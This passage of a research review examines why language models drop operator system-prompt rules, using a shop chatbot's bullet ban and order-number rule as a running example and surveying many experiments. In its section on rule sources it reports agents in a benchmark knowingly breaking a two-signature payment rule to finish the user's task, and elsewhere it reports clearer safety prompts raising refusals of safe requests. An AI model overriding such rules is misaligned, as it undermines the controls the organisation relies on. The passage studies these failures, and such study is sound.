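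This doesn't rule out dilution, because the same weakening can affect a strong rule and a weak one very differently. Mistral's odds of keeping the bullet ban fell by a factor of about 5.5. If the odds of including the incident number fell by the same factor, the inclusion rate would drop only from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent, which would be easy to mistake for no change. On this account, distance affects when a rule fails, but which rule fails first depends on their initial strength. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) also suggests that an instruction's location matters less than its content. When the same instructions appeared in different places, such as the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's description, content explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as placement did.

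A model's own replies may widen the gap between the rules it keeps and the rules it drops. In Xiang's experiments, a program could still identify a prompt's language from text the model wrote hundreds of tokens later, although the prompt's direct trace had faded. Once a model has started in French, each new French sentence makes the next one more likely. In the same way, every reply that opens with "Thank you for contacting Pellwick Home" gives the model another example to copy. The model has no examples of following the order-number rule until somebody reports a damaged item, so distance may weaken that rule more than one that applies to every reply. None of these experiments tested that directly.

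But distance can't explain the two rules that Pellwick's model dropped. The kettle message was the first in the conversation, so only the rest of a short system prompt and the message itself came between those rules and the reply.

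## Does conflict with trained habits explain the drops?

Under the default-conflict explanation, a model can drop a rule even when the list of rules and the conversation are both short. Pellwick's model would have used bullet points by default, and the ban was too weak to stop it. If this explanation is right, models should break a rule more often when they have a stronger tendency to do the opposite.

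Removing the rule and counting how often the model breaks it can be a misleading measure of that tendency. Without rule 1, hardly any reply would open with "Thank you for contacting Pellwick Home", so the model would break the rule almost every time. Yet the rule is one of the easiest to keep, because the model can open with the required sentence and then apologise for the cracked lid. A bullet ban, however, prevents the model from setting out the steps as bullets. The explanation therefore covers rules that exclude something the model was likely to do, but not every rule that asks for something new.

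### Measuring the pull towards a forbidden word

Rana's experiment with banned words comes closest to measuring such a tendency directly. Its 2,500 prompts were split equally among idioms, facts, common sense, creative writing and surreal scenes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each prompt 16 times with the expected word banned, for a total of 40,000 answers.

Rana calls the strength of the tendency *semantic pressure*, written P0. It is the probability that the expected word is the first word of the answer when there is no ban. The calculation adds up the different ways of writing the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", and requires the word to end there, so "Parisian" doesn't count. This formula fits the results:

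chance of breaking the ban = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If P0 is 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.67 and the chance is about 6 per cent. If P0 is 0.9, the expression is −0.47 and the chance is about 39 per cent.

| Chance of using the word without the ban | Chance with the ban |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
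| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 39% |

The ban had its largest effect where the habit was strongest. It reduced the behavior by about 51 percentage points in the last row and only 4 in the first, and the effects rank in the same order in log-odds. So bans failed more often against strong habits because there was more to suppress.

The formula also gives a 5 per cent chance of failure when P0 is zero, which habit can't explain. Some of these failures seem to happen because the ban names the forbidden word, which can apparently make a model more likely to write it. In 62 of the 1,004 prompts with a P0 below 0.2, the model's most likely answer was the forbidden word, and the ban had raised that word's probability by an average of 0.41.

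On any single prompt, a strong habit also predicts little better than chance whether the model will break the ban. Among the 903 prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8, the model's most likely answer broke the ban in 438 and kept it in 465.

### Where the ban succeeds or fails inside the model

Those two groups are useful because they looked almost identical before the ban. In the final layer, the average probability of the forbidden word was 0.94 in the group that went on to fail and 0.93 in the group that didn't. With the ban, it was 0.86 and 0.22. (A gap of some size was inevitable, because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the word appeared.)

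Rana estimated what the model would have written if it had stopped at each of its 28 layers. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero for the first 22 layers, and the two groups separated only in the last six.

To check that the late layers mattered, Rana copied the model's internal state from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time. When the model had obeyed the ban, copying the last layer undid the ban's effect, raising the banned word's probability by 0.38. When the model had broken the ban, copying the last layer lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had been making the word more likely. Copying any of the first 18 layers changed almost nothing.

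In 90 per cent of failures, the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not", but it also did so in 93 per cent of successes, so this difference is unlikely to explain the failures. Dilution is also an unlikely cause, since each part of the ban received nearly the same amount of attention when the ban failed as when it worked.

It is hard to say how much of the rise in failures is due to habit, because a high P0 usually means that there is only one good answer, and banning it leaves the model with nothing sensible to write. Pellwick's model, by contrast, had a good alternative because it could write sentences instead of bullets.

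A longer reply also gives the model more chances to break a formatting rule. If the model had a 3 per cent chance of starting a list at each of ten sentences, about 26 per cent of replies would contain one. The curve for one-word answers from one small model therefore can't predict how often a formatting rule will fail.

### Instructions that reverse a convention

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested longer answers and a wider range of habits. They listed conventions in the example conversations developers use for fine-tuning, then wrote eight kinds of question that require a model to break them. One question asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without separate paragraphs, numbers or bullets. Others ask for code without comments or for sentences with a set number of typing errors. The 1,012 questions were split evenly between English and Chinese,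 and judge models marked the answers.

The table shows the English scores for five of the eight kinds. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and Qwen3-235B comes in versions with and without this step.

| Kind of question | o3 | Claude Opus 4, reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | 83% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
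| Deliberate flaws in the text | 88% | 84% | 57% | 36% |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 79% | 90% | 58% | 22% |
| Unconventional formatting | 68% | 47% | 58% | 22% |
| Questions with a hidden error | 57% | 30% | 6% | 35% |

The last row has little to do with following rules. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to find the total after 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good reply would point out that no option is correct, though the question contains no instruction to check them.

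The other rows still differ a great deal. All four models usually left out the comments when told to, although developers train models to write well-commented code. Three of them had much more trouble with unconventional formatting, the kind of instruction closest to Pellwick's bullet ban. Perhaps the formatting habit is stronger, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often each model would have followed the convention without the instruction. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Some of the questions about wrong answers require exactly five right answers out of ten, so the model has to count as well as give wrong answers on purpose.

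Reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's overall English score from 40 to 54 per cent. Working through the request first may help a model take the unusual instruction into account before its trained habits shape the answer. But the version without reasoning did better on code comments and much better on hidden errors. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on more ordinary instructions, and it also describes the effect as mixed. A reasoning model therefore won't necessarily keep every operator rule better.

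Later models did only slightly better. ByteDance, which helped create the test, published new scores in early 2026 with *Seed2.0*, its own family of models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.9 per cent, Seed2.0 Pro 78.9, Claude Opus 4.5 72.4 and GPT-5.2 72.3. GPT-5.2 did no better than the earlier GPT-5, which had scored 73.7 in English and 76.0 in Chinese, although the marking may not have been identical. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

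### The same question with the opposite instruction

A cleaner test keeps the question the same and changes only what the model should do with it. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, did this with five Qwen3.5 models. They asked for either the correct option in a multiple-choice question or an incorrect one, for either the true sentiment of a text or its opposite, and for either the answer to an arithmetic problem or twice the answer. They then counted how often a model that knew the normal answer gave it anyway:

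failure rate = questions given the normal answer under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the normal instruction

Dividing by the second number removes the questions that the model couldn't answer in the first place. These are the failure rates for one set of questions of each type, averaged over three wordings of the instruction:

| Model size (parameters) | Reading questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic |
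|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 18% |

The reading questions had four options, three of them wrong, so a model told to give a wrong answer would succeed 75 per cent of the time by choosing at random. The 2-billion-parameter model succeeded only 2 per cent of the time on questions it could answer. Since wrong answers were easy to produce, something was drawing the model to the right one.

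The comparison with guessing also makes the 9-billion model look worse. Its failure rate of 25 per cent on reading questions is what random choice would produce, and so is its 50 per cent on film reviews, where there were only two labels. Of the five models, only the largest clearly did better than chance on both. (The averages hide big differences between the wordings, especially for the middle sizes.)

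The arithmetic figures are harder to interpret. If a model tried to double the answer but made a mistake, that didn't count as a failure, because the model hadn't given the normal answer. The smallest model also solved only 9 per cent of the 180 arithmetic problems under the normal instruction, so its failure rate is based on very few questions.

None of the models could reason before answering. For the reading questions and reviews, Farajidizaji and Raina took the answer from the model's scores for the first token. The model had to work out the right answer and avoid giving it without writing out any steps, which may have made habits look stronger than they would be in an ordinary reply. Farajidizaji and Raina note that their failure rate can't show why the models failed.

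### Turning up the system prompt

If a rule fails because the default is too strong, weakening the default should make the model follow the rule. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, tested a way of doing this on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step, the software calculates the model's scores for the next token twice, once with the operator's system prompt and once with a plain one such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then exaggerates the difference:

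new score = operator score + α × (operator score − default score)

Dong and colleagues call α the *system prompt strength*. At zero, the model behaves normally.

Suppose Pellwick's model is choosing between a bullet and an ordinary sentence. With the plain prompt, the bullet scores 3 higher, which gives it a 95 per cent chance. Adding the shop's ban cuts the difference to 1, but the bullet still has a 73 per cent chance. Setting α to 1 changes the difference to 1 + (1 − 3) = −1 and lowers the chance to 27 per cent. Setting α to 2 lowers it to 5 per cent.

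The clearest result came from telling models to act as a student who is bad at maths. Without the adjustment, Qwen2.5-14B got 91 per cent of the problems right in this role and 92.5 per cent when it played a good student. With α at 1, the bad student got 31.5 per cent right and the good student 90 per cent, so the adjustment made the model follow its instructions more closely without damaging its maths. With α at 2, the bad student's score fell to 11 per cent, but the good student's also fell, to 75.5 per cent.

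The results were less clear when the system prompt limited the model to one subject. Llama 3.1 8B normally refused only 18 per cent of off-topic questions. With α at 2, it refused 81 per cent, but it also accepted only 44 per cent of on-topic questions, down from 99 per cent. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance stayed stable or rose, but it fell in all five models in their results. Most of the gain could have come from the model refusing more questions, whether or not they were on topic.

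To deal with that problem, a variant of the experiment replaced the plain prompt with one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers every question, so the formula subtracted the habit itself. With α at 3, Llama 3.1 8B refused 63 per cent of ordinary off-topic questions and still accepted 96 per cent of relevant ones. Three of the other four models also refused more off-topic questions while accepting more relevant ones, but Qwen2.5-7B refused fewer off-topic questions. The method made four of the five models slightly worse at handling questions designed to trick them into answering.

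This is the best causal evidence for a pull towards the default assistant, but amplifying an instruction, like boosting attention to a prompt, could help regardless of why the instruction was weak. A strength of 1 also improved the models' scores on ordinary formatting instructions, by 1 to 9 percentage points. Dong and colleagues note that the best strength was higher for tasks that oppose the assistant's training (1 to 2) than for formatting (0.5 to 1). That fits the default-conflict explanation, although they used their own judgment to decide which tasks opposed the training and didn't measure the conflict.

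### Preferences between contradictory rules

Another way to reveal a default is to give a model two rules that can't both be kept and see which it follows. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 writing tasks. Each task came with a pair of opposites, such as all capitals against all lower case, or at least ten sentences against fewer than five. To measure a model's preference, they put both rules in the user's message, tried them in both orders, and calculated:

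bias = (R1 − R2) ÷ (R1 + R2)

R1 is the share of replies that keep only the first rule, and R2 is the share that keep only the second. If 60 of 100 replies are in lower case, 20 are in capitals and 20 are mixed, the bias towards lower case is 0.5.

All six models preferred lower case to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out particular words to including them. Other preferences varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured answers under 50 words, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured answers over 300 words.

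These biases often persisted when one of the rules was in the system prompt, where it should have had priority. The models followed a single rule 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When the user's message contradicted the system prompt, they followed the system prompt's rule in only 10 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B) to 46 per cent (GPT-4o mini) of replies on average. Habit is only one possible reason, because the user's message always came later and models often favour the later of two contradictory rules. The bias scores are better evidence of habit because they average over both orders.

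Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, used about 120,000 prompts to study how Llama 3.1 8B handles such contradictions internally. Zeng trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state just before it began to write, to predict which rule the reply would follow. The classifiers did well from around the tenth layer onwards, with a best score above 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

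This need not contradict Rana, who found that successes and failures separated only in the last layers. Rana tracked the probability of one word, whereas a classifier can use any information in the model's state. If a model nearly always follows the same rule in a certain kind of pair, a classifier that recognises that kind of pair can predict the outcome before the model has computed it.

Zeng also measured how much each rule's text directly raised or lowered the score of the reply's first token. In 26 per cent of contradictions between system and user, one rule raised the score and the other lowered it, so both were affecting the model. But the system's rule had at least as much influence as the user's in only 6.5 per cent of all contradictions. When the user's message contained both rules and claimed that most professionals followed one of them, that rule had at least as much influence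 as the other in 71 per cent of cases.

Finally, Zeng tried to strengthen the system prompt's influence by adding the average difference between the model's internal states in these two situations. On the question "What is the capital of China?", this shortened the answer both when the system prompt asked for a short answer and when the user did. Zeng concludes that the addition made the model follow instructions more strongly, whoever gave them. But the addition may only have pushed the model towards the obvious one-word answer, especially since adding a random change sometimes shortened the answer too.

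### Harder, rarer or opposed to a habit?

Rules that oppose a habit might fail for reasons unrelated to the habit. They may be harder to carry out, or training may have included few examples of following them.

Difficulty can't explain all of the results. When told to pick a wrong option, a model choosing at random would have succeeded three times out of four, and getting a maths problem wrong is easier than getting it right. Difficulty is harder to rule out for the one-word bans, which often left no good answer, and for many of the questions in *Inverse IFEval*. Models may also avoid capital letters because they are worse at writing in them. This is unclear because Geng and colleagues published each model's success with single rules only as an average over all the rules.

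Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Developers seldom train models to give wrong answers on purpose, so a model could fail at this even without a strong tendency to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe their questions both as conflicting with training conventions and as unlike anything in the training data, and their results can't separate these two explanations.

An experimenter could give models the same customer messages with no formatting rule, then choose one that usually answers in bullets and one that usually doesn't. *ReFormBench* (2026) similarly uses each model's unconstrained answer to decide which formatting rules would require a change. The experimenter would then give each model a ban on bullets and a requirement to use them, separately and in matching words. If habit is the cause, the first model should do worse with the ban and the second with the requirement.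 If one rule is simply harder, both models should do worse with it. The opposite length preferences of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B resemble the pattern expected from habit, but those models had to choose between contradictory rules.

Two models may also have had different amounts of practice with formatting rules, so the experimenter would need to compare two copies of one model. They would train the first copy on bulleted replies and the second on prose replies, using only prompts that don't mention formatting. The copies would then have different habits but the same experience of formatting rules. If the first copy broke the bullet ban more often, the habit would be responsible.

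We won't know the size of the effect in recent models until somebody runs that comparison. The best guide is probably the gap of a few percentage points that Huang and colleagues found for rules opposing a default, but part of that gap may reflect differences in difficulty and practice.

Habit explains Pellwick's bullet points better than it explains the missing order number. To avoid bullets, the model had to give up the format it would normally use for a list of steps. Rule 4 didn't require it to give up anything, because it could have asked for the order number and still given every step.

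## Does the wording of a rule explain the drops?

The common advice to "write clearer rules" can mean making a rule more specific, emphasizing it with capital letters or words like "CRITICAL", or changing its source, which might be the operator, a user or a company document. A rule in capitals can still be vague, and a specific rule can come from a source that the model gives little weight.

Testing any of these requires changing only how a rule is presented while keeping its demand the same, which is difficult. If Pellwick replaced "Keep replies short" with "Keep every reply under 80 words", the rule would be clearer, but the demand would also change. Few experiments avoid this problem, and hardly any of those that do involve operator rules.

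### The same demand in different words

The most careful test is an October 2026 audit of word-count instructions by Zhan and colleagues. It used 100 short questions, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered every question three times under each wording, and a program counted the words. The table shows how each wording compared with "Answer using exactly N words", which models followed about half the time.

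| Wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | −15.2 |
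| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | −30.5 |

The table's results for the two positive sentences come from nine models, and its other results come from eleven. Among the nine, the "avoid any number" wording was 21.1 points below the original, only 2.9 points worse than the positive sentence with the number at the end.

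Negative wording can't explain this order, because the top two sentences are both negative, and one of them is a double negative. Zhan and colleagues conclude that no single feature explains the differences, which probably reflect a mixture of length, word order and negation.

The table does contain one pattern. The first three wordings include "exactly N words", as the original does. The next four include "N words" without "exactly". In the last four, the number isn't followed by "words" at all. The phrase "exactly eight words" may simply have been common in the models' training data. But it is easy to find a pattern in a dozen finished results, so someone would need to test this one on new sentences.

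Real ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the models' difficulty. Five people read six of the wordings, and for each wording at least 90 per cent of their judgments were that it required exactly N words. All five agreed that "no length other than N words" meant this, but the models still scored 12.2 points lower with that wording.

Other demands gave different results. When six models had to use a keyword exactly once, they succeeded 77 per cent of the time with a positive instruction and 44 per cent with an "avoid" version. In most of the extra failures, the models left the keyword out, as if the instruction had banned it. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the gap shrank to 9 points. For an instruction to output only valid JSON, the "avoid" version did best, at 21 per cent against 13.

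The wording that suits one model may not suit another. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first among the eleven models with the original sentence but fifth with "Use no word count except N".

### One rule in real instruction files

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, came closer to an operator's situation by testing a standing rule. They used McMillan's rule, which requires a "@tracked" comment in every function that a coding agent writes or changes. McMillan had detected no effect from the rule's position in the file, and Tsuchida and colleagues always put it on the last line. They changed only the sentence, across 86 programming tasks with three runs each. These are the shares of sessions in which every function had the comment:

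| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment … [to] every Python function you add or modify" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment …" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment …" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

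A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never added the comment under any wording.

The differences look especially large because a session counted as a failure if even one comment was missing. If a session had five functions and the failures were independent, Sonnet 5's rates of 71.6 and 17.3 per cent would mean it marked about 94 and 70 per cent of individual functions, which is still a big effect for a change of wording.

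Adding a reason to the rule made no difference to Opus 5, hurt Sonnet 5 and helped gpt-oss-120b. The conditional version did worse than the direct one in all three models in the table. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether the condition applies. But they tested only one sentence of each type, so something else about those sentences could be the cause.

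Pellwick's rule 4 is also conditional: "If a customer reports a damaged item, ask for the order number." The shop could reword it as "Ask every customer who reports a damaged item for the order number" without changing what it requires. If the model then asked more often, the original wording was at least part of the problem. Wording is less likely to explain why the model drops the bullet ban, which is short and direct and comes with a positive instruction to write in ordinary paragraphs.

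### Vague and specific rules

Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* advises developers to state exactly what they want. Its example adds a request for as many relevant features as possible to the prompt "Create an analytics dashboard." The addition makes the prompt clearer, but it also expands the task, so a better result wouldn't show that clarity alone had helped.

The same problem affects the best evidence from a real deployment. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) studied a GPT-4o chatbot that helped people think about their careers. The first version's system prompt told it to avoid long responses, and its replies averaged 3.8 sentences. The second version's prompt told it to keep replies to one or two sentences, and the average fell to 2.3. The share of replies with no more than two sentences rose from 24 to 72 per cent.

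A reply of four sentences breaks the second rule but arguably not the first. The participants also changed between the two versions, from students to a national sample. The numerical limit probably shortened the replies, but the comparison can't show whether the model would follow a precise rule more faithfully than a vague one with the same meaning.

Nepal and colleagues report that the chatbot followed rules that were easy to check and ignored those about its manner. When told to ask "gently challenging" questions, it challenged participants in 1.2 per cent of its turns, compared with 1.1 per cent when the prompt didn't mention challenge. But it also often broke a rule that was easy to check. The first prompt told it to ask only one question at a time, yet 39 per cent of its turns contained several, compared with 42 per cent under the second prompt, which had no such rule.

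It is hard to tell whether a model has dropped some vague rules. When told not to "automatically validate everything the user says", the chatbot praised or reassured people in 52 per cent of its turns, which is a high rate but doesn't clearly break a rule against validating everything. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) examines 37,286 moderation decisions from a large Reddit forum, using the same rules at different levels of detail. The most detailed rules lowered a measure of ambiguity by 9.4 points, to 8.8 per cent, compared with rule titles alone. The vague versions mainly made it unclear whether a decision was justified, rather than making the decision clearly wrong.

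### What clearer prompts changed

In a larger experiment from November 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the clarity of whole system prompts (*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*). They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority, such as refusing harmful requests, asking clarifying questions or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity. The vague prompts only named the priority, the explicit ones added conditions for acting on it, and the third level also gave a default for doubtful cases, such as "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default".

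Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the prompts to 13 models with the same safe and unsafe requests. If a model refuses more of the unsafe ones, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may be refusing more of everything. To separate the two, they used a method from psychology called signal detection theory:

discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share to a position on a bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

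Clearer prompts made the models more willing to refuse without reliably making them better at deciding when to do so. The average c fell from 0.51 with the vague prompts to 0.36 with the clearest, while d′ barely changed (2.36 and 2.41). At those averages, a model given the clearest prompts would refuse about 80 per cent of unsafe requests instead of 75, but also about 5.8 per cent of safe ones instead of 4.6.

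Part of this result is unsurprising, because the clearest prompts contained new instructions, some of which told the models to refuse when in doubt. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding detail, not of stating the same demand more clearly. The evidence on recent models is also limited, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the safe and unsafe requests in this analysis, while each of the ten open models answered 850. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first labelled the replies, and a human rater agreed with 72 of 105 final labels.

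Still, the distinction is useful for any rule with a condition. Suppose Pellwick added to rule 4 that dents and missing parts count as damage, and that the model should ask for the order number if in doubt. The model might then ask more customers with damaged items for the number, but also more customers whose items are undamaged. To find out, the shop would have to test messages about undamaged items too.

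### Capital letters and commands

Many operators write important rules in capitals. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, found that capitals attract a model's attention. They took questions from standard tests, put the correct answer in capitals wherever it appeared in the text, and measured how much attention it received. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the answer's share of attention rose by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.85 points when the rest of the text was in lower case.

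Alternating capital and lowercase letters, as in "cOrReCt", attracted the most attention from the models but made them less accurate, by as much as 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The two text models that reason before answering hardly reacted to capitals.

None of this shows that a model will obey a rule in capitals. Dillitzer and colleagues didn't test any rules, and their capitals pointed to the right answer. In "Do not use BULLET POINTS", the capitals would point to what the operator wants to prevent. Rana's experiment with banned words suggests that naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to write it. An operator would need to test the same rule with and without capitals to find out whether they help.

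Stricter wording doesn't always improve compliance. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests models on system-prompt constraints that conflict with the user's request, and words each constraint at three levels of strictness. Average compliance rose from 78.3 per cent at the first level to 93.2 per cent at the second, then fell to 85.0 per cent at the strictest. Between the last two levels, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6 to 41.1 per cent, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6 to 82.0 per cent. The stricter versions also ruled out overrides more explicitly, so they differed in more than tone.

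Changing a rule's verb can also change what it requires. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave 12 models the role of a company's purchasing assistant, with an environmental regulation in the system prompt. Suppliers that met the regulation cost nearly twice as much as the others. With no fine mentioned, changing "expects" to "recommends" cut Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 100 to 8 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2's from 96 to 78 per cent. The model gpt-oss-120b complied every time under all seven verbs tested. A recommendation is normally optional, so Grok's drop is hardly a failure to notice the rule, and "we recommend" is the wrong wording for a rule that the operator means to be mandatory.

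*Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which advises developers to "dial back any aggressive language". These models respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier ones, so wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" can make them use the tool too often. As with the clearer safety prompts, the model may apply the instruction more often without getting better at judging when it applies.

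In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* acknowledged that the company had been giving its own coding agent too many constraints. Some requests contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", a conflict that the capitals don't resolve. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends labelled tags to separate instructions from background material, which organises a prompt without adding emphasis. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 advises developers to start with the smallest prompt that does the job instead of carrying over every old instruction. This advice is based on the companies' experience, and none of it comes with a controlled comparison of emphasis.

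### Who the rule comes from

A model may read a rule, understand it and still decide that something else matters more. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 open models working as agents in simulated organisations. In one task, a user asks the agent to make a payment that needs two signatures but has only one. The user mentions the requirement in one version of the request. In another version, the requirement appears only in a finance document that the request refers to, and the payment software shows that a signature is missing. In both versions, the agent can't finish the task without breaking the rule, and the user has no authority to waive it.

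When free to stop, the agents broke an average of 4.7 per cent of the rules stated by the user and 32.2 per cent of those in documents. When the software kept prompting them to continue, these averages rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent. All 12 models broke document rules more often than user-stated rules, but the gap varied widely. When free to stop, six models broke between 50 and 66 per cent of the document rules, and the other six broke no more than 6.2 per cent.

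One explanation is that a rule in the user's request may stand out more than one in a document. But in 98.3 per cent of the document-rule violations under pressure to continue, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such violations sampled, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

These agents hadn't overlooked the rule, which makes it more likely that they judged the user's request to have more authority than the document. This fits the reasons they gave. In 83 per cent of the sampled violations under pressure, the agent cited the user's goal. When the user states the rule, the agent can also tell that the user knows about it and expects the agent to respect it. Otherwise, the agent may assume that the user just wants the job done.

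But the experiment doesn't fully separate authority from salience. An agent can write a rule down and still be influenced more by a sentence in its opening instructions, and the reasons it gives for its actions may not be the real causes. The two versions also differ in specificity, because the user identifies the affected items, while an agent with only the document has to combine the rule with information from the software to identify them.

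In a further test, the user could say that the finance document is binding without repeating its rule, which would raise the rule's authority but not its visibility. In another, the software could show the rule again just before the payment, which would make it more visible without adding to its authority. If only the first change reduced violations, authority would be the better explanation.

Okamoto and colleagues provide some further evidence that authority matters. When they added a policy from the company's board that put cost savings first, five of the 12 models complied with the environmental regulation at most 4 per cent of the time, whatever the fine. The regulation was still in the system prompt, directly after the board's policy, so it was no harder to see. But the policy also included an instruction to save money where the expected fine was less than the cost of complying. The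 models may have been following that instruction regardless of its source.

None of these tests gave a model the same operator rule from two different sources. If Pellwick moved its rules from the system prompt to a returns document that the model looks up, the results for document rules would be a reason to check whether the model still followed Pellwick's rules. Those results wouldn't predict how often the model would fail, because Lee and colleagues compared documents with users' requests, not with system prompts.

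## Does the gap between training prompts and deployed prompts explain the drops?

The training-mismatch explanation is that models drop rules because they learned from short prompts and operators give them long ones. Published training recipes can show whether this gap exists. Showing that it causes the drops is harder. Longer prompts also tend to contain more rules and put more distance between the rules and the model's reply, so researchers would have to change the training itself to isolate the gap's effect.

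### How large the gap is

Most open training recipes use no more than about six rules per prompt. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts with one to six rules that a program could check. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used one to five rules, with an average of about three. The Rufus-Air recipe from Chang and colleagues used two to six.

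Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 rules in real system prompts after removing extremely long prompts and prompts with no checkable rules, so the average is only a rough guide to what operators write.

The best measurements of deployed prompts come from *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which collected the system prompts of 50 agents, including the coding tool Cursor, and added user requests to make 707 test prompts. These average 11.9 rules and 1,723 words, and the longest has 15,630 words. (Elsewhere the paper gives nearly the same average in tokens, which would be closer to 1,300 words.) Prompts in IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, average 1.5 rules and 36 words.

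The agents' prompts therefore had about twice as many rules as the largest prompts in these recipes, and the coding tasks in *Harness-IF* had at least four times as many. Pellwick's prompt, with eight rules in about 80 words, is just outside the training range.

Training examples differ from deployed prompts more in the number of rules than in length. The fine-tuning examples for Rufus-Air averaged about 4,900 tokens, and some reached 120,000. Much of that text was worked reasoning and records of agents using tools, so a model can get plenty of practice with long texts without much practice at following twenty rules throughout one.

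Outsiders can't measure the gap for the leading commercial models. Mu and colleagues note that OpenAI has described how it trains models to give system prompts priority, but has said little about the data. They found only a high-level overview in Meta's reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Chang and colleagues make the same complaint about models with public weights, because developers disclose the least about the details another team would need.

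### Training on more rules per prompt

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the maximum number of rules in each training prompt from one to six. Models trained with up to five or six rules did better than models trained with up to three, both on IFEval and on IFBench, a new test with unfamiliar rules. IFEval prompts have at most three rules and IFBench prompts at most two, so matching the maximum number of rules in training to the test did not give the best results. Extra rules may give a model more practice per prompt. The result therefore supports training on more rules, but it doesn't show that a mismatch between training and deployed prompts causes failures.

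A closer test comes from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*. They started with Tülu 3 Persona IF, an existing set of training prompts, and added rules until the average was 13.4 per prompt. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on either the original set or the expanded one, and tested them at four levels, with more rules at each level. This is the all-rules pass rate:

| Model and training set | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
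|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 19.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, expanded | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 19.5% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, expanded | 14.5% | 13.0% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

Training on longer lists made both models slightly worse at the first level and better at the other three. The average pass rate over those three levels and both models rose from 3.3 to 7.0 per cent. The mismatch explanation predicts this pattern, because the benefit appears only where the test prompts have more rules.

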